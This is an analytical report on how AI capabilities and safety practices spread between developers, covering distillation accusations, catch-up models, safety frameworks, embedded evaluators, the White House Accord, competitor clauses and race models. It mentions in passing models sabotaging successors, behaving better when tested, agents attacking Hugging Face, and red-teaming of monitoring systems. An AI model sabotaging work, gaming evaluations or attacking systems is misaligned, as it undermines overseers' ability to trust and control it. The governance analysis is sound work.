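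In June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest such campaign it had seen. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Alibaba did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. It quotes Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, calling the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

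On 8 September three American security agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six Chinese companies of model distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) summarises their advisory and reports new figures from Anthropic. The figures cover different periods, but the daily averages are about 1.6 million exchanges for Alibaba, 860,000 for DeepSeek, 250,000 for Moonshot, 200,000 for Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and 20,000 for Xiaomi. DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about 80 times what Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

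China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling on a wide scale, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

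The ministry's reply addresses whether distillation is legitimate more than whether it happened. The accusers have given fairly specific reasons to think that it did, though outsiders cannot check the account records. But as EconoTimes notes, the disclosures do not quantify how much the data improved anyone's model. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) claims that Chinese developers have stayed close only through their talent, distillation and loopholes in export controls. It puts the American lead at "at least several months" and says that stopping distillation and closing the loopholes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially from those policies, and the forecast depends on how much distillation improves rivals' models, which nobody has measured.

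### A model of catching up

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers a way to think about that effect. Gan is interested in two rival countries, but the equation applies equally well to two companies. A follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month:

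follower's monthly progress = a + δG

Here a is the follower's own research speed, G is the capability gap and δ (delta) is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. Copying is fast when the leader is far ahead and there is a lot to learn. It slows as the gap closes and stops when the follower catches up.

The model distinguishes between two measures of a leader's advantage. The lead is how many months the follower is behind while both keep moving. The catch-up time is how many months the follower would need if the leader stopped. If the follower has been keeping pace, the lead is G/(a + δG). The catch-up time is:

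T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG/a

Here u measures copying relative to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops, and ln is the natural logarithm. The catch-up time is longer than the lead whenever the follower copies at all, because copying is its main source of progress and contributes less as the gap closes.

In an example with a 6-month lead, a 12-month catch-up time and an initial gap of 100 points, the follower must gain 16.7 points a month to keep pace. Solving the two equations gives about 13.3 points a month from copying and 3.4 from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower closes 69 points of the gap in the first six months and takes another six to close the remaining 31. By the end, it gains little more than 3.4 points a month.

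If the leader slows to half speed instead of stopping, the follower never overtakes it. The gap shrinks towards about 37 points, where copying and the follower's own research together just match the leader's pace. But the smaller gap means the leader can't stop for as long later, because the follower would then catch up in about seven months.

In Gan's full version, research speeds up as chips accumulate and as AI systems help to build their successors. Gan takes the 6-month lead and 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and solves for the amount of copying they imply. In the result, copying closes 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Gan says that the 81% is implied by the calibration rather than measured.

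The answer depends heavily on those inputs. In the simpler version with constant speeds, a 6-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time imply that copying supplies 80% of the follower's progress. With the same catch-up time, a 4-month lead would imply 94% and an 8-month lead would imply 58%. If the catch-up time were no longer than the lead, the share would be zero. Nobody has observed a catch-up time, because no leader has stopped for long enough while its rivals kept going.

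The monthly rate can still help estimate when the pooled ratio would fall. In the earlier example, the pooled ratio fell below its original level once B had copied more than 69% of A's capability gain and none of the safety. If B copies 10.6% of what remains of that gain each month, it passes that point after about 11 months. A developer that judged its release after six months would find the pooled ratio still higher than before the release. At a monthly rate of 20%, the ratio would fall below its original level after about six months.

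A fixed rate is a simplification. Distillation can start within a day of a release, while a new training method may barely help rivals for months and then help them a great deal all at once. The rate also depends on what the leader chooses to sell or publish.

### Would rivals have found the same things anyway?

A short lag doesn't prove copying, since companies that read the same papers, buy similar chips and compete on the same benchmarks may well reach similar results within months of each other. Epoch AI weakly guesses that Chinese developers have stayed a steady distance behind the leaders because the compute gap has also been roughly steady, an explanation that doesn't require much copying. It also notes that MiniMax and Zhipu still use far more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which would make little sense if they could simply copy the leaders' results.

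The objection changes how much responsibility A bears for B's progress. If B would have made the same discovery three months later without A, A's release gave B a three-month head start rather than a permanent gain. The capability spillover should count only what B would not otherwise have had at that time. That could be a small share of B's progress even if B's model closely resembles A's.

Lag figures cannot show how much a follower copies the leader, because in Gan's equation a follower that does all its own research can trail by six months just as steadily as one that mostly copies. If the leader stopped, the independent follower would catch up in six months and the copier in twelve, assuming constant speeds.

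Cutting off rivals' access to a leader's model is a more practical test than waiting for the leader to stop, and Anthropic's new countermeasures against distillation may provide such a test. If copying from Claude was important, the companies that relied on it most should now fall behind comparable companies that did not. It would take a few model generations to find out, and the result could be hard to interpret if the companies switched to copying another American model.

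A follower's strengths and weaknesses can also suggest whether it learned from Claude's outputs. If it did, it should be weakest where Claude refuses to answer. The Decoder argues that K3 fits this pattern, since Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with hacking and K3 did much worse at developing exploits than on general benchmarks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they were measuring skills that ordinary customers can hardly access. The inference is reasonable, but Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking. It would be better to compare related skills of similar difficulty, including some that Claude readily helps with and some that it refuses to help with.

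Access to chips complicates every version of the test. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios also accused Moonshot of having access to advanced Nvidia chips that fall under American export controls. Extra chips speed up a developer's own research, which raises a in Gan's equation but does not change δ. A company that caught up this way would have evaded a trade restriction without necessarily copying anyone's model. If the government tightened chip controls at the same time as distillers lost access to rivals' models, a widening lag would not show which change had mattered.

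Researchers can measure how much distillation can contribute by training two copies of the same model, one with a stronger model's outputs and one without, and comparing the results. To learn how much it actually contributed to K3 or R1, they would need the developers' training data and dated experiment records, which would show whether a technique was already working before the rival's model appeared.

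## Do safety practices spread as fast as capabilities?

A developer that copies a rival's capability has a strong reason to use it, because customers pay for a better model. The developer can also learn how a safeguard works from a published paper for almost nothing, but using the safeguard is a continuing burden. A program that scans conversations for signs of misuse needs computing power for every conversation, and the specialists who investigate its alarms must be paid. Outside testing delays a release. A model that refuses dangerous requests also turns away some legitimate customers, such as a biologist with a question about a virus.

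The safety spillover, q, includes only what a rival puts into practice, so published promises are hard to count. Adopting a safety policy goes further than reading about one, but the policy protects nobody until staff run the tests and someone with authority acts on a bad result.

### Written safety policies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed in 2023 that developers say in advance which capabilities would be dangerous, how they will test for them, and what protections they will add if they find them. Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI published its own policy the same year, Google DeepMind followed in 2024, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so in February 2025.

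By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) could compare twelve companies' policies. All twelve describe protections for released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine say when the company would halt a release, and eight say when it would halt development. Seven commit to tests that try to draw out a model's full capabilities, which matters because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. The promises that could burden a company most are less common, though most of the twelve have made them.

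Some companies that promised a safety policy have not produced one. METR reports that sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies and that four more joined later.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon adopted the policies about 17 months after Anthropic did, whereas open-weight models in early 2026 trailed the leading models by about four months. The comparison is loose because any of these companies could have written a policy in weeks, so the delay mostly reflects how much they wanted one. It is still relevant because q also depends on willingness.

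There is some evidence that companies act on what they have written. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, although it had not established that the model needed them. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic was evidently running the monitoring and letting outsiders test it.

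### The pledge on embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late:

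- A model can do harm inside the company, for example by sabotaging its successor.
- Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, which a test of the model does not examine.
- A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

Apollo argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the attack that OpenAI's agents made in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo evaluates models for a living and wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument is still sound.

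Anthropic moved first. In October its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can redact passages in a few categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

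Anthropic also withholds customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers and the architecture of its models from evaluators. It fears that evaluators who also work for other companies could leak the architecture. An evaluator who helps safety practices spread could also spread capabilities, which gives developers a legitimate reason to restrict access.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

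thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each team access to some of its researchers' resources, according to what the particular evaluation needs, while an employee can follow up something unexpected. That criticism seems fair. OpenAI may still widen the access, since it calls this a first phase.

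This pledge spread much faster than the written policies had. Altman matched it almost immediately, and OpenAI had begun a narrower version within about two months. But the agreements cover access and publication, so a company that receives a bad report will still decide for itself what to do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

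### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models during training and use, particularly for dangerous skills and for breaking into systems they should not touch.
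2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks it again from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone acts on them.

The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. So two signatories could both comply while one runs much harder tests than the other.

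In early December there was little evidence of compliance, and none of the companies' deadlines had passed. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, says that officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same January date.

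Anthropic and OpenAI had already begun work with outside evaluators, and both connect that work to the accord. Their evaluators may satisfy its third layer, but Anthropic had promised embedded evaluation before the accord existed, so the accord deserves little credit for it. A better test of the accord's influence is whether the other four signatories hire auditors who get similar access. The accord also binds nobody outside the United States. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not sign, although several of them make models that could affect the global ratio.

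### What nine companies do

The broadest comparison of company practice is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. It used public documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about, choosing how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

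| Company | Overall | Score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
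| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

Z.ai is the most useful example because its GLM-5.2 trailed Claude by only about four months on AISI's short cyber tasks. The index's reviewers credit Z.ai with some safety research built into its products and some means of responding to incidents. Yet the index reports that Z.ai had no published safety framework in June 2026, nearly three years after Anthropic's first, even though a written policy is the easy part.

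The three leading companies do much better at sharing information than at existential safety, which covers their plans and controls for systems that might match or exceed human abilities. This fits the idea that companies find it easier to disclose information than to put protections in place. Existential safety may also be harder, since nobody knows how to control such a system reliably.

Even where a framework exists, it may not effectively bind the people who wrote it. The index recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override their safety advisers. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release.

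Of the eight companies that the institute had also graded in winter 2025, four received lower overall grades (OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek) and only Meta received a higher one. Small changes don't prove much, because the institute had added two indicators and a reviewer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, which is firmer evidence. Anthropic did so in a 2026 rewrite, which it justified mainly as a response to a collective action problem, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the index as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

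The index has weaknesses as a measure of q. It relies mostly on what companies disclose, so a secretive company with good safeguards may look like a careless one. On two indicators, companies score higher for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, though a company could reasonably decline to do either. The index also leaves out Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3. Still, the lowest-scoring companies would need a very large hidden safety effort to close a gap of this size.

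Open-weight models make safety practices even harder to spread. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing its weights, and everyone who downloads the model gets those refusals. But the people who run it can weaken or remove the refusals with further training while keeping the model's capabilities, and they can leave out any separate filter the developer recommends. A safeguard in an open model therefore lasts only as long as each user chooses to keep it, whereas a company that serves a closed model from its own computers can impose filters on everyone who uses it.

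### Clauses that let safeguards fall

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found at least six company policies that consider risk relative to competitors' models: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Under these policies, a company might lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

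OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, and can then lower its own safeguards only if that would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed a similar reduction, on the grounds that it would add little risk, and committed the company to then pressing the US government to regulate. The policies of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are less explicit. Meta, for instance, asks whether a catastrophe would be impossible without "this particular model".

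The reasoning has some merit. If a would-be attacker can already get help from a badly guarded model, strong safeguards on an equally capable model may achieve little while their owner loses money and customers. These companies are, in effect, using the global ratio to decide how strongly to safeguard their own models, and they are assuming the weakest-link rule.

The earlier example shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose developer A cuts its safety from 60 points to 25, which is still more than B's 20. The lowest ratio in the industry remains 0.25, so nothing has changed under the weakest-link rule. But the pooled ratio falls from 0.444 to 0.25 (45/180), and the most capable developer's ratio falls from 0.60 to 0.25.

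Williams and colleagues give several reasons to think total risk would rise. To use the clause properly, a company has to know what a rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it. Companies struggle to judge even their own models, and rivals keep some safeguards secret. A company under commercial pressure may also be tempted to overestimate a rival's capabilities or underestimate its safeguards.

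Even with perfect information, the weakest-link rule applies to misuse only if attackers know about the least guarded model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more harm together. The rule also fits accidents poorly. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, whatever other chatbots do. The risk of losing control of a system can also add up across developers.

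One defector might persuade every other company to cut its safeguards quickly, but companies could also erode safety standards gradually, through small cuts that each look acceptable. Suppose six companies each make one such cut a year for three years, and each cut adds an independent 0.2% chance of catastrophe. Each company can truthfully call its latest cut small, but together the 18 cuts create a risk of about 3.5%. Unless somebody tracks the total, it may grow unnoticed. The clauses that Williams and colleagues quote from Anthropic and OpenAI also contain no promise to restore safeguards if the rival improves.

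The brief describes what the policies permitted in October 2025 and does not name any company that had used such a clause. Its most persuasive comparison is with aviation, where no airline could expect a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had more passenger deaths.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

One technique from safety research, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), did spread to nearly every developer. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to teach AI systems goals that nobody could write as a formula. They showed people pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and asked which was better. They trained a second model to predict those choices and used its predictions as the reward for training the original system.

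OpenAI later applied RLHF to language models. In its 2022 research on InstructGPT, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Companies had a reason to use RLHF even without a safety argument, because it let them please customers with a model less than a hundredth the size. OpenAI used it in ChatGPT, released that November, and competitors adopted it too.

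Christiano defended the work in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers needed a working basic method before they could make progress on harder problems, such as supervising systems whose work people can't easily check. He also thought RLHF had sped up AI development only modestly, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well at the time, and others would have developed RLHF as it became more valuable. He added that holding it back might have led people to underestimate what their models could do, with a more abrupt jump when they found out.

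Critics replied that this underrates ChatGPT's effect. RLHF had helped turn an awkward text predictor into a product that millions of people wanted, and the product's success drew money and talent into the field and pushed competitors to hurry. On this view, the harm came mainly through the resulting race, which a comparison of training methods would miss. The critics also doubt that safety researchers needed to do work that companies had strong commercial reasons to do themselves.

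Nobody can rerun 2022 without RLHF, so neither side can settle the matter. But if others would soon have invented it, the researchers deserve less credit as well as less blame, because they brought forward both the safety and the capability by only a short time. The strongest part of Christiano's defence is therefore the harder research that RLHF made possible, though it is still unclear whether that research has succeeded.

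The spillover condition shows why wide adoption was not enough to make RLHF good for the global ratio. Suppose a technique gives A and B each 3 points of safety and 8 of capability. Even though both have adopted it, the pooled ratio falls from 0.444 to 0.439 (86/196), because the technique's own ratio of safety to capability, 0.375, is below the starting pooled ratio. If it gave each of them 5 points of safety instead, the pooled ratio would rise to 0.459 (90/196).

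A rival can also adopt RLHF without using it for safety. One company can reward a model for refusing to help with a weapon, while another rewards it only for being pleasant and useful.

### Why companies might share safety and guard capability

There is a reasonable economic argument that safety practices should spread more easily than capabilities. If Claude can do a customer's job and ChatGPT can't, the customer will notice and switch, so Anthropic benefits from knowing something that OpenAI doesn't. Serious safety failures, however, are rare, so Anthropic would struggle to prove that Claude is less prone to them. A customer blackmailed by ChatGPT might well give up on AI altogether, so each company has an interest in its rivals' safety. Airlines have a similar interest, and American carriers share flight data with their regulator to find hazards early.

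If this is right, companies will publish their safety research and keep their capability research secret. That would raise q and lower p, the opposite of the usual worry. But the same argument implies that companies will do too little safety work, because each can free-ride on the others.

The argument is weaker where customers can see the safety work. Customers think a model is worse when it refuses harmless requests, so a company that learns to refuse only the right ones has a commercial advantage and a reason to keep its method secret. A reliable way of controlling very capable systems could be even more valuable, and its owner might hesitate to share it with competitors. Customers may also tolerate a model that sometimes misleads them if it is better at their work.

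The leading companies' good grades for information sharing offer some support, but they mostly reflect disclosures about products and risks, not whether rivals can reproduce a safety technique. Secrecy also hasn't stopped capabilities from spreading through distillation, staff moves and the mere news that something works. The economic argument is much better at explaining why a company would give away its safety research than why a rival would pay to use it.

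### How much the law requires

A common rule can make adoption compulsory, and some people hoped that voluntary policies would lead to one. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes a hope that, with enough political will, regulators would treat companies' existing practices as a "floor". The White House Accord also acknowledges that its measures could later become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

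California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, including how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. The duty to comply matters most because it makes a voluntary promise legally binding. But the developer still writes much of that promise. If its framework allows weaker safeguards in response to competitors, it could arguably lower its safeguards and still comply with the law.

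The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them a way to show that they comply. The code is more specific about thresholds than the California provision. According to METR, companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. European law is unclear about competitors, though. Williams and colleagues think that the code lets a company consider openly available models when it decides how well to secure its own, but they find it unclear whether the same is true for other safeguards.

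New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. The Future of Life Institute also lists Illinois's SB 315 among state laws in force or forthcoming. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI produced fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, so the law may already be improving what companies write.

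Regulation has done less to equalise what developers do. Mistral came last in the index even though it is based in the European Union, a leader in AI regulation. The reviewers attribute the Chinese companies' ratings largely to China's rules, but those ratings were only D- and F. Laws that require a developer to publish and follow a framework also do little to stop someone else from removing the safeguards from a downloaded model.

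Courts might impose liability for some conduct that these laws permit. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five operators liable. An AI company that lowered its safeguards because a rival had weaker ones might face a similar liability claim. It would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because it had once put safeguards in place to prevent it.

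## Can capability gains that stay private still lower the global ratio?

When developer A gained 6 points of safety and 8 of capability and none of these gains spread, the pooled ratio rose from 0.444 to 0.457. That result assumed developer B carried on as before. A can keep its methods secret, but it can't easily hide a better product, a jump in revenue or a hiring spree. B may respond to any of these, or just to a rumour.

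A fairly small response is enough. Any one of these would push the pooled ratio back below 0.444:

- B moves staff and computing power from safety to capability. If each point of safety it gives up buys one point of capability, 1.7 points will do it.
- B raises more money and expands both kinds of work in their present proportions. Its own ratio stays at 0.25, but the pooled ratio falls below its old level once B has grown by about 16%.
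- B releases its next model sooner, with less testing, and loses about 2.4 of its 20 points of safety.

As with copying, only what B would not have done anyway counts against A. Under the weakest-link rule, A's private gain affects the global ratio only through B's reaction.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, warned in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competitive pressure could lead AI companies to underinvest in safety. The strength of this pressure depends on what a company gains by hurrying, and researchers have built several formal models to try to work that out.

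### A race in which the winner's safety decides

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, c, between 0 and some maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

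Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The two options are equally good when s = Δ/e, so this is the most safety the leader can keep without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake. With an enmity of 0.8 and an advantage of 0.2, the leader's safety is only 0.25. The leader gives up safety because of what the second team could do, even though the second team hasn't copied anything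 or cut its own safety.

In this model, the effect of a private gain depends heavily on who makes it. If the leader doubles its advantage to 0.4, its safety rises to 0.5. If the second team makes a discovery that halves the advantage to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.125. So the model supports the worry about private gains when a follower makes them, but counts against it when the leader does.

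The number of teams and their enmity also affect the risk. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ is 2, which means that capability can add up to twice as much to a team's score as dropping every precaution:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
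| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does more information about capabilities. A team without this information chooses its precautions for an average race. But a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and two teams that know they are closely matched both have a reason to take fewer precautions.

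Sometimes, though, the risk is lower when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams, when capability matters little and enmity is moderate (µ and e both 0.5), the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if everyone knows everyone's. Extra teams can also lower the risk slightly when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With µ at 4 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams cut corners here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

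The result on information does not hold in every model. Emery-Xu, in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, finds that public information is less risky than private information, except when small differences in capability decide the race.

Enmity is the easiest of these factors to change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds a pledge by every company to donate part of any enormous profits. Suppose the companies pledge half, and each considers a gain for the chosen causes only 20% as bad as a disaster. Losing the race is then less bad for each company, and the effective enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.44. The leader with an advantage of 0.2 can now maintain a safety level of 0.45 instead of 0.25.

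The useful part of the model is the second team's calculation, which would be much the same in a more realistic race. These percentages are not forecasts, because the model's teams choose only once, can't raise money to improve their capability, and always lose speed by taking precautions.

### Races in which nobody can see the rival's progress

If information makes races more dangerous, secrecy about private gains might be good, but Fudenberg and Koh conclude nearly the opposite. In their model, disaster threatens only once capability outruns safety. The two firms can change speed at any time, and they can avoid all risk by advancing exactly as fast as safety does. One thing that can keep them at that pace is each firm's threat to race if the other does.

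Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a new model stays hidden inside the company for a fixed time before release. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that races secretly for six months will have a lead worth three months of full-speed work by the time its rival notices. It keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. A longer delay makes racing in secret more tempting.

When the risk from racing is low, the firms won't hold back, however short the delay. When the risk is high enough, they can keep holding back however long the delay, because racing is too dangerous for the racer itself. In between, they keep holding back only if the delay is short. A developer's hidden progress can therefore do harm before anybody learns what it is, because the mere possibility of it weakens a rival's reason to hold back.

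The two models disagree mainly because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once. They can learn that a race is close, but they can't punish a rival for speeding up. Real companies change their plans every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic in this respect. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release. That seems sensible, but it may not work near the end of a race, because *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that verifying research slows a race during development but makes its final stage less stable.

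### More firms and more money

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting resources into speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while putting them into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays the firm.

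Suppose the industry has a fixed pool of money, chips and researchers. A single firm that owned the whole pool would have no competitor to beat by hurrying. If five firms each own a fifth, any of them can improve its odds of winning by moving resources from safety to speed, while all five bear the extra danger. All five do this, which cancels much of the advantage each hoped to gain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same pool among more firms raises total speed and makes catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives.

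They also identify a critical market size below which a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Above it, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

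Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 2 points, and otherwise the firm that builds it first gains 1 point. That firm can expect to lose 0.2 points (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2). But if a rival is going to build AGI regardless, a firm that drops out can expect to lose 0.8. Every firm would prefer that nobody built it, yet none gains by quitting alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* derives a similar "suicide region" from a different kind of model, based on the theory of investment under uncertainty.

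Whether raising more money makes AGI safer also depends on the critical size. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can also make it safer, because a firm with more money may spend some of it on precautions. Above the critical size, more money makes AGI both earlier and more dangerous. So it is not necessarily bad if B raises money in response to A's success, but it is hard to know whether today's industry is above the critical size.

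Polborn's earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), found instead that two competitors are typically the worst case and that adding more makes everyone less reckless. In its model, the benefit of being slightly more reckless than everyone else is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of competitors. This falls from 0.25 for two competitors to 0.09 for ten, because a small advantage rarely decides a contest with many competitors. In both models, one developer is less dangerous than two, but the models differ on the effect of adding more. The number of competitors is therefore a poor guide to the danger unless one also knows how much a small advantage is worth.

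Caution also erodes in Polborn's model, because the chance of catastrophe depends only on the least restrained developer. A more careful developer can loosen its restrictions to the same level and compete better without adding risk, so every developer ends up as reckless as the most reckless one. Companies use the same reasoning when their policies let them lower safeguards to match a rival's.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors slow down too. Conversely, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A developer that counts only the benefits of its head start therefore leaves out the reaction it will provoke from rivals.

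### An experiment with human players

These models assume that people calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

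The player who got furthest won a prize of 100 units, but could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The risk of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

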